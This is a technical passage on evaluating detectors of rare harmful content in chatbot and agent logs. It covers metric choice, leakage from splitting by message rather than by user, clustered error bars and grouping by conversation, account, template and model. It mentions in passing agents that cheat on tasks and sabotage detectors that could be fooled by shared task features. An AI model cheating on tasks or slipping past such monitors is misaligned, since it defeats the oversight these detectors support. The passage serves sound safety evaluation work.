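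### Accuracy, AUROC and precision–recall curves

In the invented example, the leak barely changes accuracy, which is 99.90% with the window split and 99.47% with the unit split. Accuracy can even rise as a detector gets worse. Bullough and colleagues studied data in which many exploits were already public when the vulnerability was disclosed, so nobody needed to predict them. When they removed those cases, sensitivity fell from 33.4% to 2.7% and precision from 51.9% to 17.1%, but accuracy rose from 90.9% to 95.6% because exploits were rarer in the remaining data.

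AUROC is the full name of the measure that many studies call AUC. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. A precision–recall curve plots precision against sensitivity, and the area under it is the AUPRC. With the normal scores assumed above, the invented detector gets these results:

| Measure | Window split | Unit split |
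|---|---|---|
| AUROC, at any prevalence | 0.9996 | 0.986 |
| AUPRC, balanced test set | above 0.999 | about 0.99 |
| AUPRC, prevalence 0.1% | about 0.93 | about 0.42 |
| Precision at the threshold, prevalence 0.1% | 48.7% | 12.3% |

An AUROC of 0.986 may look better than it is when harm is rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can deceive readers, because people misjudge what a low false positive rate means when harmless cases are so numerous. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) makes the same argument. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects AUROC for tasks that must limit the share of flags that are false alarms, and it limits that share instead of the false positive rate.

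The AUROC also comes almost entirely from thresholds that nobody would use. At a false positive rate of 1%, the invented detector would raise about 10,000 false alarms for at most 1,000 true ones, and no operator would accept a higher rate. The part of the ROC curve below that 1% limit can add at most 0.01 to the area.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend AUROC. They simulated classifiers on 10,000 cases, with 1, 9 or 99 negative cases for every positive one. AUROC was the same at all three ratios, but AUPRC changed drastically even though the classifiers had not changed. In a further simulation, the same point on the ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 when one case in ten was positive and 0.39 when one in a hundred was. They argue that the ROC curve hides nothing, since anyone who knows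 the prevalence can calculate precision from it. AUPRC depends on both the quality of the classifier and the share of positive cases in the test set, and subtracting the score of random guessing, or dividing by it, does not separate the two.

Richardson and colleagues state that the defence holds only if the added negative cases resemble the existing ones. When they added only very easy negatives to data on antibodies, AUROC rose and AUPRC did not change. A developer can therefore raise a jailbreak detector's AUROC without improving the detector, by filling the test set with easy negatives such as cooking questions.

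McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, show exactly how the two areas differ. If t is the score of a randomly chosen harmful case, then

AUROC = 1 − average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [F(t) / share of all cases that score above t]

AUROC counts every false alarm equally, whereas AUPRC gives more weight to those at high scores, where the detector flags few cases. If a harmful case ranks just below a harmless one, swapping them improves AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves AUPRC more near the top. McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric should depend on how serious each kind of error is, not on how rare the positive cases are. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more serious error, and AUROC when misses are, or when nobody yet knows how the model will be used.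 They found 424 papers claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which cited no source for the claim.

They also found that AUPRC can favour groups in which positive cases are more common. In a simulation where 5% of cases were positive in one group and 1% in the other, selecting changes by AUPRC mainly helped the first group, and in one version it made the ranking worse in the second. A developer who selects a detector by AUPRC could similarly neglect the languages or topics where harm is rarest.

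Researchers agree that precision depends on prevalence and AUROC does not, but they disagree about which property is useful. For comparing detectors across datasets with different shares of harm, Richardson and colleagues' case for AUROC is stronger. Brabec and colleagues show that a change in prevalence can reverse how two detectors rank by AUPRC. AUPRC is also hard to measure with few harmful cases, and *Resolving power* (2023) examines whether its emphasis on low false positive rates is worth the loss of statistical precision.

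The full AUROC is a poor guide to whether leakage matters in deployment, because a drop from 0.9996 to 0.986 can mean five times as many false alarms. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial area under the curve that stops at a maximum false positive rate, and use 10% in their own work. That limit is still far too high for the invented detector, since it would allow 99,900 false alarms per million messages. The limit would have to be 1% or lower.

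An operator who has already chosen a threshold needs neither area, because the sensitivity and false positive rate at that threshold, together with the prevalence, determine how much harm the detector will find and how many false alarms it will raise. How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a flag does. Showing 5,000 people a helpline banner they do not need does little damage, but wrongly suspending 5,000 accounts would be a serious failure.

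## Scoring by window or by unit, and the error bars that follow

All the rates for the invented detector so far count messages. An operator who reviews whole conversations or suspends accounts needs rates that count conversations or accounts, which can be very different from the message rates. Counting these larger units also shows how little evidence a test contains when a few people sent most of the harmful messages.

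### Splitting and scoring are separate choices

A developer can combine either split with either way of scoring. The split determines which data the detector is exposed to before the test, and the way of scoring determines what counts as one case.

| | Score each window | Score each unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Window split** | How well the detector labels the remaining windows of units it has partly trained on | Whether it flags a fragment of a unit after training on the rest, which matches almost no real use |
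| **Unit split** | How well it labels windows from new units, with long units counting most | How many new units it labels correctly |

Reporting results by conversation does not remove leakage if the developer split the data by window, because the detector has still trained on parts of the test conversations. The test also contains only fragments of those conversations. In the earlier example, the window split put nine of conversation A's 40 messages in the test. A random draw of nine would miss all four harmful messages about a third of the time, and the conversation would then look harmless.

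A unit split with window scoring has no such leak. It suits an operator who acts on single messages, for example by blocking a reply. If the operator sends whole conversations to a reviewer, the developer should score conversations, which requires a rule for turning message flags into a verdict on the conversation.

### From window errors to unit errors

The simplest rule flags a unit as soon as the detector flags any of its windows. If a harmless unit has n windows, each with a false positive rate F, and the errors are independent, the chance that the detector flags the unit is

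1 − (1 − F)ⁿ

With F = 0.1% and 200 windows, this is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%.

| Windows in the unit | F = 0.01% | F = 0.1% | F = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18.1% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% | over 99.99% |

To flag only 1% of harmless units with 200 windows each, the detector would need a false positive rate of 0.005% per window, or one in 20,000.

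Real errors are correlated, which lowers the false positive rate by conversation. In 1,000 harmless conversations of 200 messages each, a detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% by message wrongly flags about 200 messages, however the errors are distributed. If the errors were independent, they would fall in about 181 conversations, or 18%. If each affected conversation had ten errors, they would fall in 20 conversations, or 2%. If all 200 errors were in one conversation, the rate would be 0.1%.

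False alarms cluster by user because whatever triggers the detector tends to recur in the same person's messages. Under the unit split, the invented detector flagged 0.5% of harmless messages overall, but 41% of those from novelists and nurses and 0.09% of those from everyone else. If each user sends 200 messages, independent errors at the average rate would flag 63% of harmless users at least once. The two separate rates would flag about 17.5%, including nearly every novelist and nurse.

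Sensitivity converts in the same way. If a unit has k harmful windows and the detector catches each with probability S, it catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − S)ᵏ

At a sensitivity of 70% per message, this gives 91% for two harmful messages and 99% for the four in conversation A. Correlation lowers these figures as well. If the detector flags every harmful message from 70% of people and none from the other 30%, sensitivity by person stays at 70% however many messages each person sends.

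Detectors also flag some harmful units for the wrong reason. A detector that recognises no harm could still have a false positive rate of 0.1% per message. In a conversation with four harmful and 196 harmless messages, it would have an 18% chance of flagging at least one harmless message if errors are independent, and the conversation would then count as a correct detection. Sensitivity by unit is therefore hard to interpret without the false positive rate by unit.

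The any-window rule raises the false positive rate much more than it raises sensitivity. With S = 70% and F = 0.1% per message, the ratio S/F, which determines precision at a given prevalence, is 700. When scoring whole conversations of 200 messages, with four harmful messages in each harmful conversation, the ratio falls to about 5.5. An operator could instead require two flagged messages. If messages are flagged independently, this reduces the conversation-level false positive rate from 18% to 1.7% and still catches 93% of the conversations with four harmful messages. But it catches only 13% of those with a single harmful message, like conversation C.

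The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini show the same problem in a real system. Each token is a small window and the prompt is the unit, so the probe has to combine token scores.

| How the probe combines token scores | Harmless prompts flagged: short / long | Attacks missed: short / long |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the highest score for each of 20 sets of weights and adds them | 1.12% / 82.14% | 9.51% / 0.0% |
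| Averages all tokens | 1.05% / 0.5% | 13.69% / 99.13% |
| Takes the highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 0.7% / 1.23% | 8.58% / 3.03% |

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. With that many tokens, a probe that uses the highest score nearly always flags something, while a probe that averages all the scores dilutes the attack until it disappears. The long prompts also contain whole code repositories, and the probes differ in other parts of their design, so length is not the only difference. Still, a false positive rate measured on short units is clearly a poor guide to the rate on long ones.

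### When long units dominate the average

Suppose one user sends 90 harmful messages and the detector flags them all. Ten other users send one harmful message each and the detector misses all ten. Sensitivity is 90% by message but 9% by user.

One remedy is to calculate the rate within each unit and then average over units, which gives every user the same weight. This works for sensitivity, since each harmful user has at least one harmful message, but less well for precision, because a user without any flags has no precision to average. For precision, calculating the share of flagged users who are harmful is easier.

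### Counting events in seizure detection

Researchers who detect epileptic seizures have faced a similar choice about how to count. *SzCORE* (Dan, Pale and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that reports both sample-based and event-based scores. Sample-based scoring compares the detector's output with the expert's labels once per second. Event-based scoring counts whole seizures, because doctors want to know how many seizures a patient had and how many the detector missed.

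An event counts as detected if the detector's alarm overlaps the seizure at all. Experts often disagree on when a seizure starts and ends, so the standard adds some tolerance:

- An alarm may come up to 30 seconds before the seizure or 60 seconds after it.
- Events less than 90 seconds apart merge into one.
- Events longer than five minutes split into several.

The standard counts false alarms per day. A false positive rate by event would require a count of harmless events, but an hour of normal recording has no definite number of "non-seizures". Chat data avoid this problem if the developer counts conversations or accounts, which have natural boundaries.

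Dan and colleagues tried the standard on three detectors, using public collections of recordings. The results below are for patients who were not in the training data.

| Detector and collection | Sensitivity by seizure / by second | Precision by alarm / by second | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, CHB-MIT | 37.0% / 10.8% | 64.5% / 71.9% | 1.66 |
| Boosted trees, CHB-MIT | 67.1% / 48.1% | 75.3% / 52.2% | 2.09 |
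| Transformer, TUH | 76.5% / 60.7% | 53.9% / 62.4% | 40.6 |
| Transformer, Siena | 56.9% / 23.3% | 18.7% / 69.9% | 34.4 |

Sensitivity was higher when scored by seizure than by second in every comparison in the paper, because one second of overlap is enough to count a seizure as detected. Precision was usually lower, because a correct alarm that lasts a minute counts as 60 correct seconds but only one correct event, while a one-second false alarm counts once either way. On the Siena recordings, fewer than one in five alarms were correct, though someone who read only the precision by second might expect most of them to be.

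Dan and colleagues call their tolerances somewhat arbitrary and say that other uses may need different ones. An overlap rule also does not penalize delay. In conversation A, a flag on message 35 would score the same as one on message 31, although a helpline banner is more useful at the earlier point. A developer who scores by conversation can separately report how many harmful messages came before the first correct flag.

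### Point adjustment

Researchers in time-series anomaly detection, which looks for faults in data such as server loads or sensor readings, tried to credit whole events but still counted single points. Under a rule called point adjustment, if a detector flags any point in an anomalous stretch, the scorer marks every point in that stretch as detected. The scorer then calculates F1, the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, over all points.

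The reasoning for adjustment was that one alarm is enough to make an engineer look, but it has a large effect on the score. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), adjustment raises sensitivity from 0.20 to 0.79, precision from 0.75 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85, with no change to the detector's output.

Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* that random scores can look like state-of-the-art results under point adjustment. On SWaT, a set of readings from a water treatment plant, random scores had an F1 of 0.969 with the adjustment and 0.216 without it.

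Suppose 10% of points are anomalous, in stretches of 500, and a program flags 1% of all points at random. By the formula for converting window errors, it hits a given stretch at least once with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. Adjustment then credits it with all 500 points in that stretch, while each false alarm still counts as one point. With adjustment, the program has a sensitivity of 99.3%, a precision of 92% and an F1 of 0.95, compared with an F1 of 0.02 without it.

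So a hit counts 500 times as much as a false alarm. Counting each anomaly once removes that imbalance, as *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) recommends. In its example, a detector finds one long anomaly and raises two false alarms. Its precision is 0.8 with point adjustment, but only one in three when alarms are counted as events. Where one warning per anomaly is enough, *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) suggests a composite F-score, which combines sensitivity by event with precision by point. The random program above would score about 0.18 on it. Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter form of adjustment that credits a stretch only if the detector flags at least K% of it.

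A chat detector's developer would repeat the mistake by labeling every message in a conversation harmful and then counting them all as caught after a single flag. One chance flag in conversation A would add 40 true positives.

In *Did We Actually Fix It?*, Lyu (2026) used 250 series, each with a single anomaly, to test the measures that replaced point adjustment. Lyu counted how often random scores achieved at least 90% of the best result from six real detectors.

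| Measure | One random attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, which rewards alarms near an anomaly | 11% of series | 60% | 98% |
| AUROC by point | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| AUPRC by point | 2% | 5% | 8% |

With one attempt, none of the replacement metrics failed badly. Reporting the best of many attempts inflated AUROC because a series with one anomaly has, in effect, one positive case, even if the anomaly spans 100 points. The AUROC of a random score therefore varies widely, and enough attempts will produce a high one. Affiliation F1 rose because it is very lenient, with a median score of 0.68 for a single random attempt. AUPRC was less affected because random scores rarely raise precision far above the share of anomalous points. The debate over prevalence leaves out this advantage, although it does not make AUPRC estimates any more certain when there are few harmful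 units.

### How many independent cases a test contains

A developer learns less about a detector from a hundred harmful messages by one person than from one message by each of a hundred people. How much less depends on the intra-unit correlation ρ, which measures how alike the detector's results are within a unit (here, a person). If ρ is 0, a miss on one message doesn't help predict the result on the next, and if ρ is 1, the detector catches either all of a person's harmful messages or none.

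With m windows per unit, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent windows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The effective sample size is the number of windows divided by the design effect, and it estimates how many independent cases would give the same uncertainty.

Take 20 harmful users with 100 harmful messages each and ρ = 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 2,000 messages carry about as much information as 40 independent ones. At a sensitivity of 80%, the standard error is

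√(0.8 × 0.2 / 39.6) ≈ 6.4 percentage points

Treating all 2,000 messages as independent would give a standard error of 0.9 points. The usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it would run from 78% to 82% under that assumption. Without the assumption, it runs from roughly 68% to 92%.

More messages from the same users barely help. With 200 messages each, the effective sample size rises from 39.6 to 39.8, and it can never exceed 20/ρ, or 40. Doubling the number of users would double the effective sample size. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) derives the same limit for people's ratings of model outputs, where a single cluster can never count for more than 1/ρ independent ratings.

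The formula assumes units of equal size, and when one unit dominates, the effective sample size is smaller than the formula gives. In the example with one user who sent 90 harmful messages and ten who sent one each, the 100 messages count as only about 1.2 independent cases if ρ is 1.

Measured correlations in language-model tests vary widely. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each rule, and ρ averaged 0.896 across 30 models. The design effect is about 40, so the benchmark is only as precise as one with about 130 independent questions, and the error bars widen from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. It therefore can't distinguish three leading models that score within one point of each other. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), treating every row of one measurement as independent would have inflated the effective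 sample size more than a hundredfold.

Even a tiny ρ can matter when units are large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 categories. For one pair of models, the correlation within a category was 0.0002, but with about 860 questions per category the design effect was still 1.19. Other pairs had higher correlations, and accounting for them changed one conclusion about whether the benchmark could distinguish two neighbouring models.

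None of these figures is for a rare-harm detector, so a developer has to estimate ρ from her own data, separately for harmful and harmless windows. With few harmful units, the estimate for harmful windows is uncertain. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the design effect to attack prompts that testers generate from templates, where 25 prompts per family and ρ = 0.1 give an effective sample size that is 29% of the nominal size. It warns that using the effective sample size in formulas for independent cases is only a first approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each unit has its own detection rate, drawn from a beta distribution.

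### Clustered standard errors

A developer can also calculate the standard error directly, without estimating ρ first. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in related groups:

SE² (clustered) = SE² (naive) + (1/n²) · Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here n is the number of windows, sᵢ is 1 if the detector caught window i and 0 if not, and s̄ is the average of the sᵢ. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different windows from the same unit. If the detector tends to catch or miss windows from the same unit together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

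Suppose 20 users send ten harmful messages each, and the detector catches all ten from 16 users and none from the other four. Sensitivity is 80%. The naive standard error is 2.8 points. The standard error clustered by user is 8.9 points, the same as for 20 independent cases.

In tests of Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The DROP ratio corresponds to a design effect of about 9. Miller advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, so readers can see how much independent evidence there is.

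The same method helps compare two detectors. Both may struggle with the same people, so a developer should take the difference between their results on each window and calculate a clustered standard error for those differences. If the two sets of results have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing them halves the variance of the difference compared with treating them as separate samples.

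### Resampling whole units

Precision and AUPRC are not simple averages, so the formula above does not fit them directly. Developers can use a cluster bootstrap instead:

1. Draw as many units as the test contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all windows of the drawn units and recalculate the measure.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
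4. Use the range that holds the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that resampling single windows would break up the units and make the confidence interval too narrow. Its method averages within each unit first, which gives all units equal weight. A developer who reports sensitivity by message has to keep the units' real sizes instead. If users have several conversations each, she should resample users, because conversations by the same person are not independent.

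*MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading text affects language models, resamples its 489 source clusters 10,000 times and includes a model in the statistical inference only if at least 20 clusters support its result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) proves that resampling whole items gives valid intervals, but the proof holds only as the number of items grows large.

With few units, the interval can be narrow by chance. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) resampled five datasets, got intervals that excluded zero, and warned that they were narrow because the five datasets were similar, not because the effective sample was large. Also, if only three of several thousand test users are harmful, about 5% of random draws will contain none of them, and sensitivity is undefined in those draws. Drawing harmful and harmless users separately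 avoids this, but three harmful users are still too few for a useful interval.

### Intervals with few harmful units

Suppose the detector catches all 20 harmful users in a test. The naive and clustered standard errors are both zero, and every bootstrap draw has a sensitivity of 100%. Yet a detector that misses one harmful user in ten would catch all 20 about 12% of the time.

An exact bound asks how high the miss rate could be before a perfect result became implausible. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of no misses in 20 independent users is (1 − r)²⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

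r = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

So after a perfect result, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the miss rate is still about 14%. Dividing 3 by the number of harmful units gives a quick approximation of this bound.

| Harmful units tested | Upper bound on miss rate after no misses | 95% interval for sensitivity if the detector caught 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 38–96% |
| 10 | 26% | 49–94% |
| 20 | 14% | 58–92% |
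| 50 | 5.8% | 67–89% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 71–87% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 75–84% |

The last column uses the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) compared it with the usual interval on simulated tests. Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. The Wilson interval and a simple Bayesian interval based on the beta distribution both did well. Clustered standard errors did not solve the problem when data were scarce, because they rely on the same large-sample approximation as the usual interval.

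A practical advantage of scoring by unit is that the developer can use the Wilson interval unmodified if she counts each harmful user once and the users are independent. For sensitivity by message, she needs something like the beta-binomial model, whose results depend on its assumptions when there are only a few users.

The false positive rate needs an interval too, even though harmless users are plentiful. If the detector flags ten of 10,000 harmless users, the measured rate is 0.1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. When nearly all flags are false, that range alone makes the highest plausible precision almost four times the lowest.

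### Folds balanced by unit and label

Cross-validation uses every harmful unit as test data once, but keeping units whole is not enough when harm is rare. If a developer randomly assigns ten harmful users to five folds (the parts of the data that take turns as the test set), there is a 48% chance that at least one fold has no harmful users. Sensitivity is undefined in such a fold.

To balance the folds, the developer can place harmful users first, starting with the user who has the most harmful messages and putting each one in the fold with the fewest harmful messages so far. She then spreads the harmless users over the folds. The Python library scikit-learn has a function for this, StratifiedGroupKFold, which keeps groups whole and balances the labels as far as it can. Balancing messages may not balance users, though. If one user sent 90 of the 100 harmful messages, the fold with that user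 will contain nearly all of the harmful messages but perhaps only one harmful user. The developer should check the number of harmful messages and the number of harmful users in every fold.

She also has to decide how to combine the folds. Each fold has two harmful users, so its sensitivity by user can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Adding up the catches and misses across all five folds gives one figure for ten users, which is easier to interpret than five percentages and their average.

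### The objection that unit splits are too noisy

When harmful units are few, some developers may prefer a window split because its results look more stable. Return to the 20 users with 100 harmful messages each, and suppose the developer tests on a fifth of the messages. Either split gives 400 harmful test messages. At a sensitivity of 80% and ρ = 0.5, the standard errors for performance on the wider population of users are:

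| Test | Harmful users in the test | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Window split, treating messages as independent | 20 | 2.0 points |
| Window split, allowing for correlation | 20 | 6.5 points |
| One unit split | 4 | 14.2 points |
| Five-fold cross-validation by unit | 20 | 6.4 points |

The objection is right about a single unit split, which tests on only four people. But the window split is much less stable than it looks. Its standard error is 6.5 points, because the messages come from only 20 people. Repeating the random split would not reveal this, since the same 20 people appear every time. Cross-validation by unit also tests on all 20 people, and it reduces the standard error to about the same level, 6.4 points, without the leakage. That figure is approximate because the five trained detectors share much of their training data.

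If leakage adds only two or three points to the score, a window split could give a score closer to the detector's true performance than one unlucky unit split would. But the developer cannot know the leakage is that small unless she also runs a test split by unit.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds helps a little, because the result no longer depends on which users happened to share a fold, but it adds no new users. After 50 repeats, the developer has 1,000 verdicts on the same 20 users. Treating those verdicts as independent would give a standard error of 1.3 percentage points for sensitivity by user, while the correct figure is about 8.9.

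Nested cross-validation keeps the test users from influencing the threshold or the decision to stop training. For each test fold, the developer splits the remaining units again into training and validation data, and uses the validation data for both choices. This removes the optimism that Del Pup and colleagues found when the same people were used for both stopping and testing, but it leaves less data for training. With 20 harmful users, five outer folds and four inner ones, the developer has to train 20 detectors, each on 12 harmful users, and set each threshold using four others.

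Reducing the noise requires more harmful units. To measure a sensitivity of 80% by user to within 10 percentage points either way, a developer needs about 62 harmful users, and to within five points about 246. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, the developer would have to label a random sample of roughly 164,000 users to find 246. Searching accounts that other detectors or user reports have flagged takes much less labeling, but the interval then applies only to the kinds of harmful user that such a search can find.

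## What to hold out in data from language models

In most of the medical studies above, the unit was a patient. A chatbot's logs contain several kinds of unit that overlap, so a split that keeps one kind whole can still divide another.

### Seven candidate units

| Unit | What training and test share if a split divides it |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Topic, mood, names and, if windows overlap, the text itself |
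| Account | Typing habits, personal circumstances and requests that the person repeats |
| Source prompt | The request behind many rewordings or many models' replies |
| Attack template | The text around different harmful requests, such as a role-play story |
| Generator model | The phrasing and refusal style of the model that wrote the examples |
| Source dataset | Format, length, subject and the rules that the labellers followed |
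| Agent task | The instructions, files and tools common to repeated runs |

Which of these a developer has to hold out depends on which of the four uses the test represents. If the detector will only read replies from one model, the developer can train and test it on that model's replies. If the operator plans to keep the detector when the model changes, the test needs replies from a model that was absent from training.

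A developer should at least keep each conversation within a single split, but conversation IDs do not show when two conversations have the same text. DailyDialog is a public collection of 13,118 dialogues with a standard split into training, validation and test data. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, compared the full text of its dialogues and found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues and 101 of the 1,000 validation dialogues also appeared word for word in the training data. Three other collections had one such copy among 390 test dialogues.

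Wen and colleagues removed the copies before they trained anything, so they did not measure how much the copies would have raised the scores. A simple bound is possible if the dialogues are about equally long. A model that gets every copied dialogue right, and a share a of the others, has a measured accuracy of

0.134 + 0.866·a

With a = 70%, this is 74%, so exact copies could add at most four points. Reworded copies could add more.

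Splitting by account matters more now that some systems carry information from one conversation to the next. In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of serious risk. ChatGPT can use them for a limited time in later, separate conversations. Suppose a note from the hospital worker's first conversation records that she mentioned suicide, and the next day she asks about finding a new owner for her dog. If a detector reads that note too, its input for the second conversation includes a paraphrase of the first. A split by conversation could put one in the training set and the other in the test set, and a search for matching text would probably miss the connection.

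OpenAI describes the notes as an aid to ChatGPT's replies and does not mention using them in a detector. But any detector that reads context from several conversations needs its data split by user. The detector may still learn that a note is a sign of risk, because notes will also exist in real use, though it should learn this from notes about users who are not in the test set.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, kept all variants of the same source material together when splitting a benchmark for AI tutors. They built 360 "trap families", each around one misconception, and turned every family into nine conversations by varying the student's confidence and how the student presses the tutor to agree. They put 108 whole families in the development set and 252 in the test set. If they had split the 3,240 conversations at random in the same proportions,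 each test conversation would have had a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of having at least one other conversation from its family in the development set.

The same applies to agents. If a developer runs an agent 20 times on each of 50 tasks, the data contains 1,000 runs but only 50 tasks. A sabotage detector could learn that agents often cheat on the task with the payroll file, and then flag all the other runs of that task.

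### Units that nest and units that cross

Conversations nest in accounts, so a developer who keeps accounts whole automatically keeps conversations whole.

Other units are crossed, so grouping the data by one can leave the other in both training and test. If a developer sends every question to 16 models, keeping each question's replies together puts all 16 models in both sets, while keeping each model's replies together does the same with the questions. Accounts and jailbreak templates are also crossed, because one person may try several templates and many people may use the same one.

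Some units that appear to be nested are also crossed. For example, the same prompt can appear in several datasets because people who compile datasets often copy from each other. Holding out a dataset therefore does not guarantee that its prompts are absent from the training data.

### An algorithm for building the groups

A developer can handle nested and crossed units together by treating the data as a network, in which a link between two records means that they should stay on the same side of the split. Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *Refnd*, describe such a method for biological data. They link records i and j if

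f(xᵢ, xⱼ) < τ

where f measures how different the two records are and τ is the largest difference at which they still count as related. For data from language models, the developer can add links for the units that she already knows about:

1. Store the conversation, account, source prompt, template, generator, dataset and task with each record, as far as she knows them.
2. Choose the units that will be new when the detector is in use.
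3. Link any two records that share one of those units.
4. Link any two records that are near-duplicates.
5. Find the connected groups. Two records belong to the same group if a chain of links joins them.
6. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test, or to folds balanced by harmful units.
7. For every test record, look up the most similar training record, and read the closest pairs.

In this invented example, the developer wants to test the detector on new users and new templates.

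| Conversation | Account | Template | Near-duplicate of | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | None | None | I |
| 2 | Ana | Grandmother story | None | I |
| 3 | Ben | Grandmother story | None | I |
| 4 | Chloe | None | 3 | I |
| 5 | Dan | None | None | II |
| 6 | Emma | None | 5 | II |
| 7 | Femi | None | None | III |

Conversations 1 and 4 have nothing in common, but they are in the same group because conversations 2 and 3 link them. If conversation 1 went into the training set and conversation 4 into the test set, at least one link in that chain would cross the split, unless the developer discarded conversation 2 or 3.

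Step 4 needs the most judgement. The developer should first remove text that every conversation contains, such as a shared system prompt, because it would make all the conversations look alike. The measure should also respond more to copied wording than to meaning. Two people who write about suicide in their own words are independent cases, but many measures of meaning would place their messages close together, and linking them would merge most of the harmful users into one group. To choose τ, the developer can read pairs whose difference is just above or below a candidate value and check which ones are copies.

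Comparing every pair takes too long for large datasets, since 200,000 messages form about 20 billion pairs. Lavertu and colleagues use a search index that finds close neighbours without doing this, so the computation grows roughly in proportion to n·log n instead of n². The index can miss neighbours, which is one reason for the check in step 7. They tested the method on short proteins. Their software accepts other measures of difference, but a developer would have to supply one for text and check that it works.

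### When one group swallows the data

Chains of links can join almost all the records into one group. If links formed at random, one giant group would appear once the average record had more than one link. A popular jailbreak can have the same effect, because it links all the accounts that used it and everything else those accounts wrote.

The developer should first look at which links hold the giant group together. Some may come from a common greeting or a system prompt that she forgot to remove. Others may not matter for the intended use. For example, if the same three generator models will be used in deployment, she can drop the links between records from the same generator.

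If the remaining links are all important, Lavertu and colleagues divide the group into communities, clusters with many links inside and few between them. They assign whole communities to training or test, then delete every training record that still has a link to a test record. This should remove few records, because most links are within communities. But in rare-harm data, the deleted records may include scarce harmful ones, so the developer should count those separately. Deletion removes only direct links, so a test record can still have a training record two links away.

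Crossed units have no natural clusters to split by, so the developer can hold out some of each kind. For example, if she has replies from 16 models to every question, she can hold out a fifth of the questions and four of the models.

| | 12 models in training | 4 new models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in training | 60% of the data: training | 20%: test on new models |
| New questions | 15%: test on new questions | 5%: test on both |

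This leaves only 60% of the data for training. The rest is used for testing, with a separate result for each part, as with Park and Marcotte's protein pairs. If the detector does well on new questions but badly on new models, she knows that it depends on the style of the models it trained on.

### A safety-judge study that grouped by question

Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) faced this situation in *Do Encoders Suffice?* when they trained small text classifiers to judge whether a model's reply is harmful. They took 9,968 prompts from 14 datasets and ran them on 16 models with various attack techniques and settings. This produced 563,216 prompt-reply pairs, an average of 57 per prompt. Seven automated judges then labelled each reply by majority vote.

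Jeon and colleagues used StratifiedGroupKFold with five folds and kept all rows with the same question text in the same fold, to stop a classifier from scoring well by memorising questions. They did not also run a random split, so the study does not measure how much the grouping changed the scores.

The gap might be smaller than in the diagnosis studies, because one model may refuse a question that another answers. Replies to the same question can then have different labels, as can data from the same seizure patient. Recognising the question would still help a detector, since some questions get harmful replies much more often than others.

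Even when the data is grouped by question, replies from the same models and to the same attack techniques can be in both the training and test sets. Reworded questions can be too, because the groups depend on identical text. This is a real possibility here, since six of the datasets overlapped with the others, which is why the team used only a sample of them.

Jeon and colleagues also tested on 1,400 prompts from two benchmarks that they had held out of training. Only some of the generators were new, since two of the four models that replied to these prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also produced training data. The test used the same four attack techniques as training. The smaller of their two main classifiers found 57.8% of the harmful replies, with a precision of 51.9%.

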